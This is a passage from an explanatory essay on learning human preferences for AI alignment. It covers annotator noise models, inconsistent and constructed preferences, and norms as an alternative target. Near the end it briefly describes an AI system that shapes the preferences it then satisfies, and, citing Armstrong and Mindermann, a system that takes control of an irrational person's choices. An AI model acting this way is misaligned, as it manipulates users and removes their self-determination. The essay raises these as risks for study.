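If the developer knew the precision was 2.94 for the easy pair and 0.62 for the hard one, she could divide the inferred gaps by these numbers and get the correct gap of 1 for both. But, as with gambles, she cannot learn the precision from the shares alone. She needs other evidence. Earlier researchers have used the annotator's expertise, the type of feedback, and signs of difficulty such as clicks and time spent.

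Adjusting precision for difficulty keeps the developer from misreading random noise, but it doesn't correct for systematic bias. If only 25% of annotators pick the better answer, she will infer that it is worse no matter what positive precision she assumes.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, try to correct systematic bias by making the precision depend on which answer the annotator chose. A second language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a known bias, such as relying too much on the first number one sees. The precision is then

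η = 1/(1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the value of D at which the precision falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. Suppose θ is 0.5 and k is 10. A choice that the judge thinks is 90% likely to be biased gets a precision of 0.02, and one with a 10% chance gets 0.98. If three annotators choose the biased answer and one chooses the correct answer, a fixed precision of 1 puts the correct answer 1.1 points below the other. With the two different precisions, it comes out 3.6 points above.

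Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to provoke cognitive biases, such as whether to continue a failing project because of money already spent. They simulated the annotators by labelling the biased answer as preferred in a set share of cases. They then trained language models on these labels and measured how often each gave the unbiased answer to new questions.

| Biased labels for each correct one | Fixed precision | Precision set by the judge |
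|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 83% |
| 3 | 2% | 68% |
| 5 | 2% | 54% |

Before this training, the model gave the unbiased answer 42% of the time. The gains are large, but they come from the judge's knowledge of which answers are biased. The trained model improved by over 80 percentage points on types of bias that the judge identified correctly more than 85% of the time, but by at most 1 point on types where the judge did little better than guessing. A developer who uses this method partly replaces the annotators' opinions with those of another language model. This is easier to defend for errors of logic than for questions of taste, and the experiment included no real annotators, so it could not show whether they would object.

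### Allowing for flipped labels

Xu and colleagues assume that an annotator first forms a preference according to the Bradley-Terry model, and that something then flips the recorded answer with probability ε. If p is the chance that she prefers A, the chance that the data show A as the winner is

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

With ε at one third and p at 95%, this comes to 65%. A developer who knew that a third of the labels on hard pairs had flipped would therefore infer a gap of 2.94 for both the hard pair and the easy one. But she would also see 65% if no labels had flipped and p was 65%, so this method also needs information that the shares don't provide.

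Like the constant-slip rule for gambles, some earlier methods assume the same flip rate for every pair. They correct for random slips but not for some pairs being harder to judge than others. Xu and colleagues instead let the flip rate depend on the length of the two answers, how predictable their wording is, and how far apart the language model's implied scores for them are. They estimate these rates while training the model.

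The researchers tested the method by deliberately flipping labels in existing datasets and checking how often the trained models picked the originally preferred answer. The results for a small model and a dataset called UltraFeedback were as follows.

| Labels flipped | Standard method | Best rival method | Xu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 71% | 73% |
| 20% | 59% | 62% | 70% |
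| 40% | 52% | 54% | 71% |

The added errors barely affect Xu and colleagues' method, but the test favours it because the simulated flips depended on features of the answers, including length, and the method used length to find them. The first row is a better guide to performance on ordinary data, and there the method beats its best rival by about 2 points. When another language model judged the trained models' answers, the method had no advantage on the unaltered UltraFeedback data.

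In principle, the method can correct some systematic errors as well as random ones. If it estimates that a label is more likely wrong than right, it trains the model towards the answer the annotator rejected. This is reliable only when the model has already learned from the rest of the data which answer is better. If most annotators share a bias throughout the dataset, the model will learn that bias as the true preference.

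### Using response times

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use the time people take to answer as a measure of how strong their preferences are. In their model, an impression in favour of one option builds up, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold and the person chooses. Counting each choice of A as 1 and each choice of B as −1, they show that

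value gap = ½ × average choice / average response time

In one test, 42 people chose between pairs of foods, knowing that they would get one food at random from the pair they chose. A language model used 16 choices by a group of people who were not in its training data to predict other choices by that group. Its predictions were right 63% of the time with the choices alone and 71% of the time when response times were included.

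Response times help a developer learn more from each noisy answer, but they do little to correct for how hard a comparison is. The average choice is 0.9 for the easy pair of answers and 0.3 for the hard pair. For the formula to give both pairs the same gap, people would have to answer the hard question in a third of the time. In the kidney experiment, they took about 9.4 seconds over controversial pairs and 7.6 over easy ones. With those times, the formula puts the hard pair's gap at 27% of the easy pair's, compared with 21% from the choices alone. Reading time would distort the results further for long texts. Response times also don't correct systematic bias, since a quick, confident mistake looks like a strong preference.

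### Allowing preferences that form a cycle

The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a single score, so it cannot represent a cycle of preferences. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer a to b, 70% prefer b to c and 70% prefer c to a. The best-fitting scores are equal, so the model predicts an even split for every pair. A model with a separate probability for each pair would predict the 70% correctly, but the developer would have no best answer to train towards.

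*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the usual assumptions less drastically. Its models first simplify each feature, as people do when they care whether a patient has any dependents but not how many, and then compare the patients. They keep a weak form of transitivity, in which the chance of choosing a over c depends only on the chances of choosing a over b and b over c. The models predicted choices between kidney patients at least as well as earlier models did, but this does not show that relaxing transitivity helped.

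Models of this kind describe more accurately how people choose, including any shortcuts that people would regard as mistakes. They don't correct random noise or systematic bias. Before using one, a developer should check that an apparent cycle persists when the same people answer again.

### Finding out which errors a dataset contains

A developer can measure random noise by giving annotators some of their earlier comparisons again, with the two answers in reverse order. This need not cost much. If she repeats 500 comparisons from a set of 10,000 and a quarter of the choices change, she can estimate the reversal rate to within about 4 percentage points. Ghafouri and colleagues note that widely used datasets rarely include such repeats.

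To measure how difficulty affects annotators' choices, a researcher can take short and long versions of correct answers and pair each with a copy containing the same error. If 95% of annotators prefer the correct short answer but only 65% prefer the correct long one, she can estimate a separate precision for each length. If fewer than half prefer the correct long answer, the annotators have a systematic bias, and she needs better-informed judges or a tool that helps them find the error.

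Both checks would miss annotators who understand the instructions differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another comforting, and each may apply that meaning consistently. To find this out, the developer has to ask them what they were looking for.

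## Whether stated preferences can be the target of alignment

Alignment means making AI systems act reliably in accordance with people's values. Most developers try to build a system that satisfies a person's preferences, an approach that *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls preference matching. If people contradict themselves, it is not obvious what such a system should match.

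Suppose a man asks an AI assistant to accept one of two job offers for him. One is a secure job at a large firm, and the other is more interesting work at a start-up that may fail. On Monday he says he prefers the secure job, and on Thursday he says he prefers the start-up. The assistant has to reply to both employers by Friday.

### The argument from inconsistency

The argument against using his preferences as the target has five steps.

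1. An AI system can aim to satisfy a person's preferences only if there is a fact about which options that person prefers.
2. People's answers about what they prefer change with the complexity and format of the question.
3. So their answers do not settle which options they prefer.
4. Nothing else settles it either.
5. So people's preferences cannot be the target.

The first step is too strong if it means a person must have a preference between every two options. The man might always turn down a third job with worse pay and duller work. The assistant can then refuse that job for him even if he has no settled preference between the other two. A target only has to settle the decisions the system will make, or include a rule for the decisions it leaves open.

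The experiments strongly support the second step, but people contradict themselves more often on some questions than on others. Participants in the kidney experiment rarely contradicted themselves on easy pairs, but did so more often when each patient had some advantage over the other. Unfortunately, people are most likely to want help with these harder choices.

Conflicting answers do not prove that there is no correct answer. If one bathroom scale reads 70 kilograms and another reads 73, the person being weighed still has a definite weight. But if one surveyor counts 40 hills in a county and another counts 55, they may disagree because nobody has decided how high a hill must be, in which case better instruments would not help.

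The man may therefore have a preference that is hard to measure, or he may have no definite preference. Only the second possibility supports the fourth step. We can investigate by checking whether people's answers agree once they notice the conflict. Nielsen and Rehbeck's students usually corrected conflicting answers to a repeated question, but they corrected choices that violated the independence axiom much less often. Some inconsistencies therefore look like measurement errors, while others remain after people reconsider.

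### Stable preferences beneath the noise

Researchers can sometimes predict how people's answers will change when the question changes, as Shubatt and Yang did when they asked for probabilities instead of prices. This is the best evidence that people have stable preferences. If people do have stable preferences, the assistant needs a better model of the man's errors.

Ghafouri and colleagues consider a similar argument the strongest defence of current training methods, namely that developers could account for any pattern in the inconsistencies by adding separate error rates for each annotator and each question. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that such a model would still estimate a preference for someone who has none, however accurately it averaged her answers. They cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that people's answers on several political issues correlated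 only weakly with their own answers at another time.

More generally, a designer who wants to correct a person's errors has to know which of his choices are errors, and she cannot work this out from his behaviour alone.

### The same behaviour fits opposite goals

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides an explanation of behaviour into a goal and a planner, the procedure that turns the goal into choices. An observer sees only the choices. Suppose a man takes a sure $14 over a 50% chance of $30, and this is the only choice he ever faces. More than one combination of goal and planner fits that choice.

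| What he wants | How he decides |
|---|---|
| Safety, even if it costs him some money on average | He picks the option that serves his goal best |
| Risk, even if it costs him some money on average | He picks the option that serves his goal worst |
| The highest average payout | He picks the best option, but mistakes the 50% chance for 40%, which makes the gamble worth $12 |
| Nothing in particular | He takes sure amounts out of habit |
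| To make exactly the choices he does make | He picks the option that serves his goal best |

An assistant that accepted the first explanation would buy him insurance, while one that accepted the second would cancel his insurance and take him to a casino.

Watching a person make more choices would rule out some explanations of his behaviour, but never all the wrong ones. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. They prove that any goal still fits his behaviour when paired with a suitable planner, such as one that ignores the goal and always produces the observed behaviour.

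This ignorance can lead an assistant to choose badly. Suppose that each of two actions could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to the person. If the assistant picks one, it could do worse by 2 than if it had picked the other. If it tosses a coin, it could still lose 1 on average, half of the largest possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that no strategy can guarantee a loss smaller than half of the worst case.

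When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. By this measure, an explanation and its opposite are about equally simple, because a programmer can reverse both the goal and the planner by adding two minus signs. The explanation from habit is simpler than most, since the program only has to list what the person does.

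A realistic explanation probably needs a longer program. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner has to specify the strength of each such bias in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann prove their results about reversed and trivial explanations for any reasonable programming language, but they only argue informally that the realistic explanation is more complex. The reversed explanation is a problem even without that argument, because choosing the simplest explanation does not distinguish what a person wants from the opposite.

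None of this implies that people lack preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is playing as though his is even stronger, and she calls his bet. She may want to win money and think her cards will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and think he will win because he seems confident. Her thoughts differ in the two cases, so there can be a fact about what she wants even though this one action does not reveal it.

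Asking Alice what she wants would help, but her answer is also behaviour. The observer can treat it as evidence of her preferences only by assuming that she is sincere and knows what she wants.

### Which assumptions restore an answer

To infer what someone wants, an observer needs assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable way of pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. A few of them are enough to infer what the man who took the $14 wanted.

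If people pick the option they prefer more often than not, as the logit rule implies, we can rule out the explanation that he wants risk and always picks the worst option. If people also care about what they win, and not about making particular choices for their own sake, the last explanation in the table is also ruled out. To find out whether he was cautious or had misjudged the chance, the observer can ask him what the chance was, but she then has to assume that his answer reports what he believed when he chose.

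Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a broader assumption called resource rationality, on which people make sensible use of limited time and attention. It predicts shortcuts that save effort and gives more weight to choices made after longer thought. It also rules out reversed goals, because reliably choosing what one likes least would save no time or attention. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered related ideas and doubted that they would work in practice. A shortcut might have been efficient for human ancestors, but people today do not simply want what evolution favoured.

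The observer cannot justify these assumptions with the man's choices, because she needs the assumptions to interpret those choices. Whoever builds them into a system therefore has to defend them, especially to the people whose choices the system will classify as mistakes. The assumptions can be controversial. For example, an assistant that assumes the independence axiom would treat the choices Allais defended as mistakes, as Savage did, no matter which user made them.

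### Serving people who act against their own wishes

A designer who makes the wrong assumption about what people want can harm them while trying to help. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare online platforms to the host of a party. A guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips while hoping that the host will take it away. The host concludes that she loves the chips and refills the bowl.

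In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a thoughtful one. After each item, such as a video, the impulsive self may go straight on to the next one. Otherwise the thoughtful self decides whether to stay. The platform wants only to make users happy, but it judges their happiness by how long they stay.

In an example with invented numbers, a woman wants to watch ten videos on average. Each is worth 1.5 to her, and the time it takes would otherwise be worth 1, so she gains 5 in total. Once she has had enough, further videos are worth nothing to her, so she loses 1 on each. If she then has probability p of continuing on impulse after each video, she watches p/(1 − p) unwanted videos on average.

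| Design of the platform | Videos watched | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|
| Impulse carries her on 50% of the time | 11 | 4 |
| Impulse carries her on 80% of the time | 14 | 1 |
| Impulse carries her on 90% of the time | 19 if she starts | −4, so she stays away |
| As in the first row, but she wants 20 videos | 21 | 9 |

If a video platform makes its videos harder to resist, a user watches more and benefits less, until she suddenly quits. If the platform offers enough good videos to hold her interest for longer, she also watches more, but she benefits. The platform cannot distinguish these changes using viewing time alone.

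Stated preferences have an advantage here, because a guest who cannot stop eating chips can still say that she wants the bowl moved. But the designer has to assume that what she says matters more than what she does. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the thoughtful self's preferences as the person's actual ones, though they note that one could also say she has two inconsistent sets of preferences. Their choice is reasonable for a guest who regrets eating the chips, but harder to defend for someone who makes strict plans out of guilt and is happier whenever she breaks them.

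### Preferences that people make while answering

Perhaps the man had no preference between the two jobs until the assistant asked. On Monday he had just paid his rent and was thinking about security, and on Thursday he had come out of a dull meeting. In *The construction of preference*, Slovic (1995) argues that people often construct preferences while answering. He asks in what sense a preference exists if equivalent ways of asking produce different rankings. According to research that Simon (2008) reviews, people are also often unsure what they prefer and change their preferences while deciding.

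Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, conclude that measuring preferences is more like architecture than archaeology, because the interviewer helps build the values she records. They therefore want a "building code" for asking questions.

However, people may have to construct an answer even when a question already has a correct one. Few people have thought about 17 × 24, but anyone who works it out properly will get 408. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018), in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, argue that construction is compatible with rationality as long as people do it reasonably. They also object that the usual tests of consistency assume the context of a choice contains no relevant information. Someone pricing an unfamiliar wine, for example, may sensibly take the range of prices on a list as a clue to what such wines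 are worth, in which case her answer changes with the list only because she has learned something from it.

Arithmetic is a good comparison only if different reasonable methods lead to the same answer. If the man compares the jobs carefully in several ways and keeps choosing the start-up, it hardly matters that he had no preference before. If each method leads him to a different job, the designer has to justify relying on one of them.

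Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest looking at what people construct their preferences from. In their model, a person first evaluates the options by separate standards, such as how interesting and how secure a job is, then weighs these evaluations against each other where he can, and finally decides. His evaluations may be more stable than his choices. If he always rates the start-up as more interesting and less secure, the assistant can rely on those ratings, even though he keeps changing how much weight he gives each standard.

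Because people partly construct their preferences when they answer, there is a special risk when an AI system both asks the questions and tries to satisfy the answers. In a preference reversal, people put a higher price on a long shot but choose the safer gamble. A system with a long shot to offer could therefore ask for prices, and one with a safe gamble could ask for a choice. Each system would satisfy the preference it recorded, but its question would have partly created that preference.

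### Options that people cannot compare

The man may also understand both jobs perfectly and still be unable to say that either is better, because interesting work and security matter to him in different ways. In that case his preferences are incomplete. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows that his answers can look like noise if someone forces him to choose.

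Their model has a separate utility for each thing the person cares about. When he has to choose, he combines them with a weight that varies from one occasion to the next. Let Δ₁ be the start-up's advantage in interest and Δ₂ its advantage in security, which is negative. If the weight on interest has an average of t and a standard deviation of τ, then approximately

P(start-up) = Φ([tΔ₁ + (1 − t)Δ₂] / [τ|Δ₁ − Δ₂|])

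where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

Suppose the start-up is better by 5 in interest and worse by 4 in security, and his weight on interest averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. He chooses the start-up whenever that weight is above 4/9, which happens 71% of the time, so if asked twice, he will give different answers about 41% of the time. If the start-up were instead better by 1 in interest and equally secure, its average advantage would still be 0.5, but he would practically always choose it.

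Shubatt and Yang's theory of difficulty predicts the same pattern. Their ratio, which is lower for harder comparisons, is 1/9 for the first pair of jobs and 1 for the second. Choices that fit their theory may therefore also come from people who cannot compare the options. We cannot tell which theory is right from how often people reverse their answers.

A researcher can look for other evidence by adding "I cannot compare them" to the possible answers. She can also raise the start-up's salary slightly. If the man found the two jobs exactly equally good, even a small raise should make him choose the start-up, but if he could not compare them, it may make no difference. Noise can also hide the effect of a small raise, so she would have to try several amounts.

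Some people who say that they cannot compare two options may only need help with the details. In *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (Valenzuela-Stookey, 2020), a person can put an exact value on a gamble only if it has few enough different outcomes. Otherwise, she compares it with simpler gambles that are clearly better or worse. Suppose that a woman values every dollar equally but can only handle two different outcomes. She is offered a gamble that pays $0, $10 or $30 with equal chances. It is clearly at least as good as one that pays $0, $0 or $30, which is worth $10, and no better than one that pays $10, $10 or $30, which is worth $16.67. She can say that she prefers the gamble to a sure $9 and prefers a sure $17 to the gamble, but she cannot say how the gamble compares with a sure $13. She could make that comparison with a calculator, but a calculator would not help the man work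 out how much security an interesting job is worth.

The distinction affects whether an AI system should leave a decision to the person. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, an assistant can act, do nothing or defer. Say that the man will take the secure job unless someone accepts the start-up's offer. The assistant thinks that there is a 75% chance that the start-up is better for him by 10 units and a 25% chance that it is worse by 10. Accepting the start-up's offer itself has an expected gain of

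0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5

If it defers to him and he picks the better job 90% of the time, the expected gain is

0.75 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.25 × 0.1 × 10 = 6.5

So the assistant should defer. But if it takes his 71% as a measure of how often he is right, it will mistake his difficulty in comparing the jobs for incompetence, expect deferring to gain only 4.6, and accept the job without asking him. An assistant that was certain about a person's preferences would not defer to them if they sometimes made errors, because it would expect to learn nothing from them.

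Benavoli and colleagues prove that if a person makes no errors and can report that two options are incomparable, deferring to that person is never clearly worse than acting or doing nothing. But people do make errors, and then whether deferring is clearly worse depends on the case. Some people will also say they cannot compare two options just to avoid thinking about them. If the man cannot compare the jobs, handing the decision back to him respects that but does not help him much.

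### What people would want if they knew more

Designers could also aim at informed preferences, what a person would want if they knew the relevant facts and had thought them through. People hope for something similar from a helpful friend. If the man does not know that the start-up will run out of money in two months, an assistant that has this information should not simply act on the answer he gave on Thursday. Aiming at informed preferences would also correct the choice of the worse marble lottery.

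Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution. It works when people change their minds because they learn something, but preferences also change in other ways. People adapt their preferences to what is available to them, including in oppressive or addictive surroundings, and sometimes they try to change what they value.

Suppose that after a year at the start-up, the man would love the excitement and pity his friends at large firms, but after a year at the large firm, he would value his free evenings and think start-ups foolish. Either way, he would know his own job thoroughly and prefer it, so his informed preferences would support whichever job the assistant accepted for him. Reflection may not settle disagreements either, as Slovic and Tversky found with the independence axiom.

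Predictions of what somebody would want under conditions that will never occur are also hard to check. If the man protests, the system can always reply that he has not reflected enough. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this could lead to a system taking control of an irrational person's choices. If it has worked out his goal and pursues nothing else, it will do better that way than by leaving the choices to him. They note that their mathematical framework does not yet include self-determination, which most people would say was missing.

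### Norms in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the target of alignment should instead be standards suited to an AI system's role, and that everyone affected should help agree on those standards. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant does not claim certainty about what a person wants. It recognises that some choices are hard, helps the person make an informed decision and does not pretend to know which option is best. It also lets people's values develop without manipulating them, and it may refuse to help them harm others.

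In their view, developers already do something like this. When annotators compare two answers, they usually judge which is more helpful or less harmful, rather than which they personally would like to receive. These judgments are evidence about a standard, even though developers call them preferences.

Under this approach, when the man has no settled preference, the assistant can set out the terms of both offers, tell him that he has given two different answers and leave the decision to him. A preference-matching system has no instruction to do this unless a designer adds one.

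But people have to interpret norms, and they disagree about those too. Developers who learn a norm from human comparisons therefore face many of the same measurement problems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave the exact standards to society and acknowledge that an assistant would still have to learn each user's preferences. A rule to respect the man's values, for example, does not specify how much he values security.

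They think developers can still rely on preferences in some settings. Someone buying groceries or planning a trip is usually willing to trade quality against cost or time against comfort, and a single score may describe that person's preferences well enough. They think the approach fails when a system has to assist someone across many parts of life and over a long time.

### What to do when the answers conflict

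A designer's instructions to the assistant should depend on why she thinks the man gave two answers.

| Her explanation | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| He has a stable preference and made an error | Ask again on other days and in other formats, and act on the estimate once it is precise enough |
| He constructs his preference as he answers | Ask in a form close to the real decision, present both jobs fairly, and record his reasons along with his answer |
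| He cannot compare the jobs | Let him say so, record no preference between them, and defer to him |
| He lacks information or has not thought enough | Give him the missing facts and time to reconsider, then ask him again |
| She thinks that an assistant should not make this choice for him at all | Help him to compare the jobs and leave the acceptance to him |

The designer will rarely know in advance why a user's answers changed, so the assistant should start by trying to find out. It can check that the user understands both job offers, show him his two answers and ask him to explain the change. If he says he misread the start-up's salary on Monday, the assistant can discard Monday's answer. If he says he thinks about different things on different days, asking ten more times would show how often each consideration comes to mind, but not which of them should decide his career.

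If the assistant declines to infer a preference, its later actions have to reflect that. It should not record the start-up as his choice just because he mentioned it last, or conclude from Monday's answer that he wants safer investments. A developer who trains a reward model on such comparisons can keep "cannot compare" as a separate answer, since a forced choice would teach the model a difference in value that the annotator did not report.

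Deferring takes time and attention, so it makes little sense for small decisions. If the man contradicts himself about which of two similar sandwiches to order, the assistant can pick either. With the jobs, it should ask both employers for another week. If they refuse and it cannot reach him, it should follow any instruction he gave for such a case. If he gave none, it should choose the reply he could most easily reverse, rather than treat its best guess as his preference.
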